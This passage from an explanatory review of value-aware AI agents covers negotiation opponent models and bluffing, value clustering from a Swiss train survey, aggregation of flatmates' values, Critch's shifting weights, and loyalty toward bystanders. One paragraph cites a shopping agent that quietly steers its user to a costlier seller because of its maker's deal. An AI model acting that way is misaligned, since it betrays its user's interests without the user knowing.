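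Frequency models are a simpler alternative. They typically count how often each option appears in the partner's offers and how often the partner changes its position on each issue. If nine of ten offers from Ines's agent include "friends only" while the proposal about her name keeps changing, an agent using the model infers that she prefers friends only and cares more about the audience than about her name. *ChargingBoul* (2025), a negotiating agent, updates a frequency model with every offer it receives and uses the result to decide when to concede. Frequency models don't need a schedule of expected concessions, but they still rely on partners keeping their position on the issues they care about.

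Recent methods also use what the negotiators write. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends Hindriks and Tykhonov's framework with a language model that extracts evidence from their messages. If Ines's agent writes that her school must not see the picture, Frank's agent learns from one sentence what might otherwise take many rounds to work out. The method still assumes that the partner's demands decline over time.

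*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses CaSiNo, a collection of dialogues in which people bargain over supplies for a camping trip. Each negotiator has a private order of priorities, one of six possible. Earlier work predicted the final order. The new method gives a probability to each of the six orders after every turn, and trains a smaller language model to produce these probabilities. The paper evaluates them with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and the truth. Summed over the six orders, a perfect prediction scores 0, an even guess 0.83, and complete confidence in a wrong order 2. Unlike simple accuracy, the score penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones. The dialogues come from real people, which is unusual in this field, but priorities among camping supplies are quite different from values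 such as privacy.

### How bluffing defeats the model

Hindriks and Tykhonov accept that partners may not always concede steadily, but argue that most have to make some concessions to reach a deal. Their method can also reveal a partner who bids at random, because none of the hypotheses then gains much probability. The agent can respond by holding firm until a good offer happens to arrive.

A partner who bluffs consistently is harder to detect. Suppose that Ines puts recognition first, but her agent has worked out that Frank's agent makes concessions to people who seem to want privacy. Ines's agent therefore offers to share only with friends 80% of the time, as it would if she put privacy first. These offers are no evidence of her values, so the correct probability that she puts privacy first stays at 0.5. But Frank's agent still assumes that Ines's agent would make this offer only 30% of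 the time if she put recognition first. Each such offer therefore makes it more confident that she puts privacy first, reaching 88% after two offers and more than 99% after five.

Frank's agent could allow for bluffing. If it assumes that half the people who put recognition first bluff this way, one offer raises the probability of "privacy first" to 0.59 and a second raises it to 0.64. However many offers follow, the probability never goes above two thirds, because a persistent bluffer and someone who really wants privacy make the same offers. To tell them apart, the agent needs another kind of evidence, such as whether Ines shares her other pictures widely. Even if Ines really does put privacy first, her offers alone can never fully convince Frank's agent.

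The concession model has a similar weakness. It treats the partner's opening offer as its ideal, so when Ines's agent opened with "no name" and then accepted her name under the photograph, the model counted this as a sacrifice. If she wanted her name there from the start, she gave up nothing, and Frank's agent may give up something real in return. A frequency model can be misled in the same way, because a partner can keep repeating a demand it doesn't care about.

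### Learning from a whole society

When an agent uses other people's behaviour to understand its own user, it doesn't need an accurate model of any one of them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a society by one grounding that everyone shares and a small number of value systems, each belonging to a cluster of people with similar priorities. A single value system for the whole society would misrepresent many of its members, while a separate one for each person would need a lot of data about everyone.

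The method uses three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Coherence** measures how well the grounding agrees with people's judgements about one value at a time, such as which of two trains is more comfortable.
- **Representativeness** measures how many of a person's own choices the cluster's weights predict correctly, averaged over everyone.
- **Conciseness** measures how often the two most similar clusters would choose differently.

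The program searches for the most coherent grounding. Given that grounding, it searches for the highest ratio of conciseness to (1 − representativeness), which favours a few distinct clusters that each fit their members well.

It has to learn the grounding and the weights together. An example from the paper's supplement, applied here to trains, shows why. The two numbers in each cell are a train's scores for speed and comfort.

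| Train | First grounding | Second grounding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Both groundings rank the trains in the same order on speed (A, C, B) and on comfort (B, C, A), so they are equally coherent. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under the first grounding, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort give A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match her order. Under the second, no weights can match it, because A beats B only if speed weighs more than comfort, and B beats C only if comfort weighs more than speed. A program that settled on the second grounding before looking at anyone's choices would be unable to represent her preferences.

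The algorithm works as follows:

1. It creates several candidate solutions, each with an arbitrary grounding and arbitrary weights for every cluster.
2. It picks a candidate, favouring the better ones, and assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict that person's choices.
3. It adjusts the grounding and the weights to fit these choices better and to push similar clusters apart. A penalty grows whenever coherence falls below the best level reached so far, which gives the grounding priority.
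4. It repeats the assignment and the adjustment several times. This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard technique for finding groups in data.
5. It sometimes adds or removes a cluster and changes the numbers at random, because the earlier steps can get stuck on a poor solution. It then keeps the best candidates and continues.

### What the train study found

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on survey data from 388 people in Switzerland. Each person chose between two train routes nine times, for 3,492 choices in total. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. People only stated which route they would prefer and didn't have to travel on it, but these were everyday choices, unlike the trolley dilemmas.

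The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. With a single value system for everyone, the program matched 80.7% of each person's choices on average. Using two clusters raised this to 81.5%, and using three raised it to 84.5%. Two clusters had the best ratio of conciseness to error, but the researchers preferred three because two hardly improved on one. The table shows the three clusters, averaged over ten runs.

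| Cluster | Largest weight | People | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Comfort, 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time | Time efficiency, 0.70 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost | Cost efficiency, 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% |

The clusters differ clearly, since even the two most similar ones would disagree on about 43% of the choices. But using three value systems instead of one lets the program match only about one more choice for every three people. The percentages measure how well the program fits the choices that shaped the clusters, so they don't show how well it would predict a tenth choice.

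The grounding reached a perfect coherence of 1, which shows that the program can learn the rule it was given for comfort, but not that Swiss travellers agree with that rule. The travellers never said which routes they considered comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had the shorter interval, so the rule didn't apply and the program could rank either route as more comfortable. The researchers suspect that this is why the single value system put nearly all its weight on comfort. If so, that weight may partly reflect other things the travellers cared about, and an agent that told its user "you put comfort first" could mislead him.

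For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary neural network on everyone's choices without any notion of values. It matched about 96% of the choices, but its scores bore little relation to time, cost or comfort. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of a few simple values. Some of the gap in accuracy may also come from memorisation, because each person compared different trips and a flexible network can learn individual answers. Still, using weights that a user can read and dispute seems to make an agent somewhat less accurate.

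### Learning from a series of decisions

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with many steps. The program learns each cluster's weights and how a member of that cluster would behave. During learning, it shows randomly chosen people pairs of action sequences, and they say which one they prefer overall and which does better on each value. It then updates the grounding and the weights and reassigns people to clusters. Collecting comparisons during learning matters because a program that learns only from a fixed set may misjudge the behaviour it later produces.

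The tests used only simulated people. One was a version of the Firefighters task, with 15 people who had five value systems between them. In the other, a car had to reach its destination while keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumpy roads, and 28 people had 14 value systems between them. The table gives representativeness on comparisons the program hadn't learned from. PbMORL is an existing algorithm that also asks questions but doesn't look for clusters.

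| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| 2025 method, without further questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method also requires simpler answers than PbMORL because people answer only for themselves, whereas with PbMORL they may have to make judgements based on any set of priorities. According to the paper, the number of questions must still come down before the method is practical.

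In the car test, the program found between four and six clusters, although there were 14 value systems, so it grouped people with different priorities together. It still predicted most of their preferences. Its grounding for comfort agreed with only about 75% of the simulated people's judgements. The researchers gave all the simulated people in each test the same underlying grounding, so the results can't show what happens when people disagree about what safety or comfort means. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a shared grounding may not exist in a multicultural society, and both papers leave individual groundings to future work.

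### Treating a person as a member of a group

The train study shows that an agent can go badly wrong if it guesses a new user's cluster from other facts about him. The program formed its clusters without using people's reasons for travelling, and the researchers compared the two afterwards. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but only 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost cluster but only 8% of the sample. Most people in each cluster were therefore travelling for other reasons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still take the differences as a sign that the clusters are real, since business travellers would be expected to care about time and shoppers about price.

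An agent can't infer from these percentages that a shopper puts cost first, because the comfort cluster is so large that it contains most of the shoppers. By the study's averages, roughly 24 of the 32 or so shoppers belonged to the comfort cluster and only about 6 to the cost cluster. An agent that assumed every shopper puts cost first would be wrong about four times out of five. Assuming that every business traveller puts time first would be more accurate but still poor, since about 20 of the 36 were in the time cluster and 15 in the comfort cluster.

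Both methods offer some protection because they assign people to clusters by their choices, not by income or reason for travel. The 2026 version also revises the assignments as people answer more questions. The definition allows the number of clusters to grow until each person has their own. The weights are simple enough for a user to check and reject.

Other features of the methods increase the risk. The methods assign each person to exactly one cluster and give them its full weights, with no record of how close the decision was. Clusters score higher on conciseness when they are far apart, so someone whose priorities fall between two of them may fit neither. Representativeness is an average, so a score of 84.5% can include people whose choices the program predicts no better than chance.

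An agent could avoid some of these problems by treating the clusters as initial hypotheses and applying Bayes' rule, as Frank's agent did with Ines. For a business traveller, ignoring the few in the cost cluster, it would start with probabilities of about 0.57 for the time cluster and 0.43 for the comfort cluster. Suppose he then picks a slower train with fewer changes, which fits the comfort cluster's weights but not the time cluster's. If the agent uses each cluster's rate of matched choices as a rough likelihood, this one choice raises the probability of the comfort cluster to about 0.76. The group's values would matter most in the first few days, before his own choices outweighed them.

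This helps a user whom the agent sees every day, but not someone it meets once. The woman on Charlie's platform takes the same trains as the other commuters, so a program that had data only on her travel choices would cluster her with them. If most of them don't mind appearing in a stranger's picture, the program would infer that she doesn't either. The mistake would barely lower the program's score, since in a sample of 388 people, completely failing to represent one of them lowers representativeness by at most 0.26 percentage points. A message from her agent is evidence about her in particular, so Charlie's agent should give it more weight than anything it has inferred from the other commuters.

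## How can an agent combine the values of several users of its own?

Some agents have several users. A household may share one assistant, and a hospital's nurses, physicians and managers may all instruct the same scheduling agent. Combining the users' values into a single basis for decisions is called aggregation, and the agent needs to do this when users disagree, even if it knows exactly what each of them values.

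Suppose Julia, Karim and Leo share a flat and an agent that runs their home, including a camera in the hall. The agent has to weigh privacy against safety. Julia gives privacy a weight of 0.9, Karim 0.2 and Leo 0.1, and each gives the remaining weight to safety.

### Finding the closest value system

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that is closest to those of all the users. They take their measure of distance from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. For a single number, such as the weight of privacy, the distance is:

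*U*ₚ(*x*) = (*w*₁|*x*₁ − *x*|ᵖ + … + *w*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *x*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the weight that user *i* gives to privacy, *x* is the proposed consensus and *w*ᵢ is the influence of user *i*. The program searches for the *x* that minimizes *U*ₚ. For a full value system, which contains many numbers, the sum covers all of them. The program solves the problem twice, once for the users' value groundings and once for their value preferences.

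The parameter *p* can be any number from 1 upwards, and a higher *p* makes large gaps count for more. The table compares three possible consensus weights for the flat when everyone has equal influence.

| Consensus weight for privacy | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

With *p* = 1, the program minimises the sum of the gaps, which gives the median, 0.2. With *p* = 2, it minimises the sum of their squares, and Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the result is the mean, here 0.4. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest gap matters, and the consensus becomes 0.5, halfway between Julia and Leo. Other settings give results in between, such as about 0.46 for *p* = 3.

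The median follows the majority, however far away the outlier is. Julia could lower her weight from 0.9 to 0.3 and the consensus would still be 0.2. The midpoint depends only on the two extremes, so Karim's opinion makes no difference to it, and neither would ten more flatmates who agreed with Leo. Only the mean changes whenever anyone's weight does.

Unequal influence also matters less as *p* rises. If Julia owned the flat and had three times as much influence as each of the others, the median would be 0.9 and the mean would be 0.6, but the midpoint would stay at 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian.

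### What happened with real data

The 2022 paper applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. It used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and measured a country's preference for religiosity as the share of its people who considered religion important. A later version, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), added more settings of *p*. The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity. Religiosity ranks first when this figure is above 0.5.

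| *p* | Equal influence for each country | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When influence depends on population, Germany, France and Great Britain pull the consensus towards permissiveness. But the order reverses between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3, although the answers are the same. At *p* = ∞, population makes no difference. The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22, so the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

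Lera-Leri and colleagues offer this as a simplified illustration, not a finding about Europe. Georgia's figure means that 94% of its respondents considered religion important, which isn't the same as a person giving religiosity a weight of 0.94. Each country's figure already combines the views of people who disagree.

The 2024 paper also used data on 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that had consulted them on energy policy. An earlier study had estimated how each resident ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness and nature. With *p* = 2, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. With *p* = ∞, all five values tied for third place, because some residents ranked a value first that others ranked last. The tie reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus from three places to two, and raised the average gap by up to 8%.

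The extreme settings did even worse on the grounding, which recorded the values that each resident considered relevant to each of six policies. No value was considered relevant to any policy by a majority of residents. The most common choice was leadership for a policy run by the municipality, at 45.2%. The consensus with *p* = 1 was therefore that no value was relevant to any policy, while with *p* = ∞ every entry in the consensus was 0.5. Of the three settings examined here, only the mean preserved the differences between policies.

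Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot the results for a range of settings of *p* before choosing one. The same *p* can favour the majority on value preferences and the outliers on groundings, so decision-makers may need a different *p* for each. This advice is useful to a municipality with someone in charge, but less so to three flatmates. Julia benefits from a high *p*, and Karim and Leo from a low one, so arguing about *p* would repeat their argument about privacy. Liscio and colleagues recognise that people may not agree on one principle of aggregation. The flatmates could agree more easily by choosing *p* before they know who will be the outlier on which questions.

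### Adding up utilities

The gap between two weights shows only indirectly how much a decision costs someone. Another approach starts from each user's utility, a number that represents how strongly the user prefers an outcome. The economist John Harsanyi proved the main theorem about combining utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Applied to an agent with several users, it makes these assumptions:

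- Each user ranks risky options by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The agent ranks options by expected utility too.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- If all the users are indifferent between two options, so is the agent.

It follows that the agent must rank options by a weighted sum of the users' utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ. If the agent must also prefer any option that some users prefer and none oppose, all the weights are positive.

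A coin toss shows why the agent's utility has to be a weighted sum of its users' utilities. Suppose that outcome A is worth 1 to Julia and 0 to Karim, and outcome B is worth 0 to Julia and 1 to Karim. A fair toss between A and B is then worth 0.5 to each of them. If outcome C is also worth 0.5 to each, both are indifferent between C and the toss, so the agent must be too. The agent values the toss at the average of its utilities for A and B, so it has to value C at that average. The same argument with other probabilities rules out everything except a weighted sum.

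In the flat, suppose that turning the camera off at night scores 1 on privacy and 0 on safety, while leaving it on scores 0 on privacy and 0.5 on safety. Each person's utility is the weighted total of these scores.

| | Camera off | Camera on |
|---|---|---|
| Julia | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Karim | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Leo | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.90 |

An agent that gives the three users' utilities equal weight turns the camera off, although two of them would rather leave it on. It makes the same decision if it uses their mean privacy weight of 0.4, which gives "off" a score of 0.4 and "on" a score of 0.3. With the median weight of 0.2, "off" scores 0.2 and "on" scores 0.4, so the camera stays on. When users share a grounding, averaging their weights always gives the same decision as adding their utilities. Harsanyi's sum with equal weights therefore corresponds to *p* = 2, not to the setting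 that Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian.

Murukannaiah and colleagues' warning against treating value preferences as expected utilities applies to the theorem's assumptions about users. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption about the group, which here means the agent. Suppose that Julia and Karim want the flat's only parking space equally badly. If the agent adds up their utilities with equal weights, it will be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the space to Julia, but most people would consider the toss fairer. Defenders of the theorem can reply that Karim's resentment at not getting a chance is part of the outcome and belongs in his utility.

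### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and people's choices can't either. If the agent doubled all of Karim's utilities, they would still describe the same preferences, because utility has no natural unit. But doubling both Karim's and Leo's utilities would change the totals to 1.50 for turning the camera off and 1.75 for leaving it on, which would reverse the agent's decision. No observation of Karim or Leo could confirm or rule out the doubled utilities. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that science cannot test such comparisons of utility between people.

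An agent can adopt a convention for comparing users' values, but each convention involves a judgement about people. Making everyone's value weights add up to 1, as in the table, assumes that all three have the same amount at stake overall. Another convention sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. With only two options, this becomes a majority vote, and the camera stays on by two to one. Leo's view would count as much as Julia's even if he barely cared and she couldn't sleep with the camera running.

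Harsanyi thought that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that they do this all the time. An agent could look for rougher evidence, such as how many weeks of cleaning Julia would take on to have the camera off. But if she minds cleaning unusually little, her answer would make her dislike of the camera look stronger than it is. Offers of money have a similar problem, since they give richer users more say. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) suggest drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's extension of social choice theory, which can use comparisons between people if someone supplies them.

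### Users who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that users agree on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines Pareto optimal policies for users who disagree. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one user without being worse for another, with each user judging by their own beliefs. Critch found that an agent following such a policy must use each user's own beliefs to evaluate how well an action serves that user. It must also change the users' relative weights over time, in proportion to how well their beliefs predicted what the agent observes.

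Suppose that Julia and Karim share a car, and each has a weight of 0.5. Julia thinks there is a 0.9 probability of rain on Saturday, and Karim thinks it is 0.1. If it rains, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the user gave to rain, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

- Julia: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which becomes 0.9
- Karim: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which becomes 0.1

If it stays dry, the weights are reversed. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, with users in place of hypotheses.

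The reason for the shift is that it lets both users expect more. Suppose having the car on Saturday is worth 1 to either of them, whatever the weather. If the agent tosses a coin, each expects 0.5. If the agent instead gives the car to Julia when it rains and to Karim when it doesn't, each expects 0.9. Both prefer this plan, so tossing a coin is not Pareto optimal. In effect, they have made a bet on the weather, and the agent has to honour it.

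The related paper *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that Harsanyi's weighted sum follows as a special case when the users have the same beliefs. Each observation then multiplies everyone's weight by the same number, so their relative weights never change.

### Would users accept the shift?

Both users have a reason to agree to the plan before Saturday, but the loser will then have a reason to want new terms. If it rains on three Saturdays and neither of them changes their forecast, Karim's weight falls to about 0.001, and the agent almost stops considering him. This lower weight applies to every decision the agent makes, including those about the camera. Karim might reasonably object that he agreed to share a car and didn't mean to let the weather affect how much his privacy counts.

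The agreement itself is also open to doubt. Julia and Karim both expect 0.9, but only one of them can get the car. They agree on the plan only because they disagree about the weather, and at least one of them has the probability badly wrong. The economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". If he is right that it should count for less than ordinary agreement, an agent has less reason to insist on Pareto optimality when its users have different beliefs.

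The case for giving more weight to the values of the user who predicts better is strongest when users know that they disagree, understand the stakes and can withstand a loss, as two business partners might. Critch's derivation assumes that the parties have common knowledge of their situation. The case is much weaker in a hospital. If a nurse and a physician share an agent and the physician forecasts admissions better, the agent has good reason to use the physician's forecasts, but not to care less about the nurse's workload.

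Users who dislike the shift in weights could agree on one set of probabilities before the agent acts. If Julia and Karim both accepted a public forecast, their weights would stay equal. Each would give up a plan that looked better to them, but neither would lose influence for being wrong. Users could also limit the shift to particular decisions or set a minimum weight for each user. These limits can rule out some Pareto-optimal policies, but that may be worth it to keep everyone involved.

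### When one consensus represents nobody

In the flat, neither the mean nor the midpoint is close to anyone's view. The problem is worse when users ground a value differently. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. Any consensus on their priorities will put security first. But if gun ownership scores 1 on security for one of them and −1 for the other, the mean is 0, so the value they both care about most gives the agent no guidance about guns. Abia and colleagues recommend combining individual groundings only when they differ little. They also note that Lera-Leri and colleagues didn't study the formal properties of their method, although earlier work on social choice had examined some properties of the distance function it uses.

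One alternative is to have several consensuses. Clustering, as used by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, finds groups from people's choices. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, also let people limit how far they are willing to move. In their method, each person has an agent, which works as follows:

1. The agent starts with its user's value system and connects to others whose value systems are within both users' limits.
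2. It moves towards the agents it is connected to, while a second force pulls it back towards its user's original position. The pull is stronger for values that the user ranks highly.
3. It drops connections that have moved outside the limits and adds new ones that have come within them.
4. The agents repeat this until each connected group has settled on one value system.

If nobody set a narrow limit, the three in the flat would settle on a privacy weight of about 0.47. This is above the mean because Karim, whose priorities are more balanced than the others', resists change less. With narrower limits, Karim and Leo would agree on about 0.12, and Julia would keep her 0.9.

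Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the Dutch energy consultation, this time with 876 people. The widest limits produced one group and the narrowest produced 45, many with a single member. An intermediate setting gave eight groups with very different priorities. One ranked becoming a national supplier of sustainable energy as the best policy, and another ranked it worst. In the European data, the same setting split the countries into two groups, one mostly Eastern European plus Italy and Portugal, and the other mostly Western European.

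In both cases, people's value systems were closer to their group's consensus than to the single consensus produced by Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. This follows partly from the test's design, since smaller groups are easier to fit and the researchers measured closeness with the formula that their own method maximises. They also calculated the limits from the distances between value systems, so the test doesn't show what limits people would set for themselves.

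Separate consensuses help only if the agent can act differently for each group. A municipality can adopt different energy policies in different districts, and a hospital's agent can follow different priorities on different wards. But the flat has one hall, and the camera is either on or off. For shared decisions like this, Abia and colleagues suggest an aggregation that stays close to the decisions people would make rather than to their weights. They also suggest deliberation, in which people work out shared priorities through discussion.

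Liscio and colleagues want people to be able to challenge a consensus after the program calculates it. In their example about COVID-19 rules, Amber and her agent can ask the others to add a missing value to the list or to make the aggregation more egalitarian. The researchers don't want the program to make such changes by itself. A discussion can also produce options that the agent never considered. Julia might explain that she minds the camera only because her flatmates can watch the recordings. A camera that sent its recordings to a security company and kept none in the flat might then suit all three, whatever weight the agent gave to privacy.

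## How far should an agent yield to the people it affects but does not serve?

An agent's users can argue about how it weighs their values and stop using it if they lose, but the other people it affects can do neither. When Frank and his uncle Harold are in Times Square together, Frank's agent can't publish Frank's location without revealing Harold's. Even if the agent knows that Frank would enjoy telling everyone and that Harold wants privacy, it needs a policy for how much Harold's wishes count.

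Murukannaiah and colleagues call such a policy an ethical posture. An individual posture governs how one agent responds to the value preferences of the people its actions affect. A systemic posture governs how designers write the rules of a whole system, given what its stakeholders prefer. The two can differ, as when a one-sided defence lawyer works in an even-handed court. An individual agent could adopt any of these postures:

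- It can serve its user alone, and consider other people only when their reactions would affect the user.
- It can maximise total welfare, adding up everyone's gains and losses. Harsanyi's theorem supports such a sum for an agent's own users, but doesn't require the agent to include anyone else. One person may end up badly off for the sake of the total.
- It can improve the worst outcome, by choosing the action under which the worst-off person fares best. This rule is called maximin, and agent researchers take it from the philosopher John Rawls.
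- It can be averse to inequity, and treat a gap between people as a cost in itself.

Murukannaiah and colleagues compare aversion to inequity to guilt. An agent that acts against someone's value preferences accumulates guilt on its user's behalf, and the prospect of guilt may keep it from acting that way at all. The amount depends on whether the action follows a norm or breaks one. Their paper has no formula for this, but the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published one in 1999. For two people, it is:

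*U* = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *x* is what the user gets and *y* is what the other person gets. α is how much the user minds being behind, and β, the guilt, is how much the user minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α. With a β of 0.6, a deal that gives the user 8 and the other person 2 is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, so the agent would prefer an even split of 5 each.

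### The case for loyalty

Lord Brougham, who defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, said that an advocate knows only one person in the world, his client, and must protect that client even if doing so harms others. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a milder version of this duty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies it to software and describes a standard under which an agent may not use gaps or ambiguities in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents. Frank never told his agent what to do about uncles. By this standard, the agent would wrong Frank if it filled that gap in Harold's favour without Frank's consent.

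Users need a rule that agents be loyal to them because they can't easily see what an agent has given away. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose maker has a deal with the more expensive of two sellers. The user pays less than his maximum, so the agent seems helpful, but the other seller would have charged him less. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses a similar case and concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where loyalty would break the law. If agents could weigh outsiders' interests as they saw fit, such deals would be harder to detect, because a favour to a seller can look like ordinary concern for the seller's interests.

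Another reason for loyalty is that an agent knows more about its own user than about other people. Frank's agent has so little evidence about Harold that it could easily give up something Frank wants in order to protect a preference Harold doesn't have. If every agent spoke for its own user, nobody would have to rely on a stranger's agent to guess their wishes.

The best reply is that this division of labour works only if everyone has a representative and somebody decides between them. A court has an opposing lawyer and a judge, but Times Square has neither, and the man on Charlie's railway platform has no agent at all. The philosopher David Luban made a similar argument in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). Lawyers often excuse harm to outsiders by appealing to the adversary system, and Luban argued that this excuse is only as good as the justification for that system.

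The rules for lawyers and therapists also demand much less loyalty to clients than Brougham did, and they impose some minimum duties to outsiders. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie to other people on a client's behalf, and allow them to reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

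Tests and training methods for loyal agents differ on whether to include such a minimum. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* includes one in its loyalty test, where an agent representing a witness fails if it names the other people who saw the incident, even if it reveals nothing about the witness. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains agents to protect their users' interests, comes closer to serving the user alone. One of its prompts has the agent work out what the user wants, what to keep private, and which response best advances the user's long-term interests. Other people appear in the prompt as sources of information that may be biased or meant to influence the decision.

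### The case for impartiality

The basic argument for impartiality is that Harold's loss is just as large even though the phone belongs to Frank. William Godwin defended an extreme form of impartiality in 1793. He argued that someone who can rescue only one person from a burning palace should save an archbishop whose writings will benefit thousands rather than a chambermaid, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's mother.

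Most people reject Godwin's conclusion because they think that love and family give them special reasons to act. The philosopher Bernard Williams said that a man who stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife has "one thought too many". This defence doesn't cover Frank's agent, which isn't his friend or relative. Its partiality has to rest on its role, and therefore on the arguments about representation.

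The case for impartiality is also stronger when one company's software serves millions of people, because the company's choice about how its agents treat people they don't serve then works much like a law. Frank will sometimes be the companion whose location somebody else's agent gives away. If he didn't know in advance whether he would be the one posting or the companion, he would have reason to want a rule that protects companions. This argument is weaker for someone who often posts about others and seldom appears in their posts, and it depends on other people's agents following the same rule.

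A fully impartial agent, however, would hardly be working for Frank. At dinner with nine friends, he would have only a tenth of the say in what his phone does, and he would soon look for another agent. An impartial agent would also sacrifice his interests for other people's without asking him. Frank may well want to protect his uncle, and then a loyal agent that understands him will do so too. If he doesn't, it is far from obvious that the agent should make the sacrifice for him.

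Murukannaiah and colleagues allow for this reply by including an ethical posture in the agent's model of its user, along with the user's goals and value preferences. The agent's decisions should also reflect the postures of the other people concerned and that of the system. If users alone made this choice, people with inconsiderate companions would have the least protection, so the system's rules have to set a minimum, as professional codes do for lawyers and therapists.

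### Where developers draw the line

The companies that build large language models have taken positions between the two extremes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the people whose instructions count from the wider group whose interests count. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec gives priority to control by users and developers, within limits intended to prevent serious harm to users or others.

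These principles would stop Frank's agent from lying to Harold, but being considerate doesn't settle whether Harold's privacy outweighs Frank's pleasure. Anthropic mostly leaves such questions to the model's judgement, accepting that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate than fixed rules would. Writers in Lawfare object that the company keeps ultimate authority for itself and specifies little about what the arrangement means for developers and users. Outsiders like Harold have even less say, since they never chose the product.

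*Love for Believable AI* (2026) proposes more explicit limits for companion agents that favour a particular user. Designers would cap the favouritism at a stated amount, disclose it, and ensure it never lowers the quality of service for unknown users. The paper doesn't deal with bystanders, but Harold could also learn from a published cap how much less he counts than Frank. To apply such a cap, an agent needs to compare numerically what each of them stands to lose.

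### How *Elessar* decides

*Elessar*, the 2020 framework by Ajmeri and colleagues, does this with VIKOR, a method for choosing among options that score differently on several criteria. In the Times Square example, the agent can share Frank's location with everyone, with friends he and Harold have in common, or only with Frank's mother, Grace. The paper gives these weights and ratings:

| Person and value | Weight | Everyone | Common friends | Grace only |
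|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, pleasure | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank, recognition | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank, security | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Frank, privacy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harold, privacy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Harold, each of the other three | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent also rates an action by whether it complies with norms and what sanctions might follow. Harold's ban on public sharing can therefore lower an action's rating, but it doesn't rule the action out in *Elessar*.

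The agent then works as follows:

1. For each person's values, it finds the best and worst ratings among the three actions.
2. It calculates the loss that each action causes on each value: weight × (best − rating) / (best − worst). If all three ratings are the same, the loss is 0.
3. It adds up an action's losses to get *S*, and takes the largest single loss as *R*.
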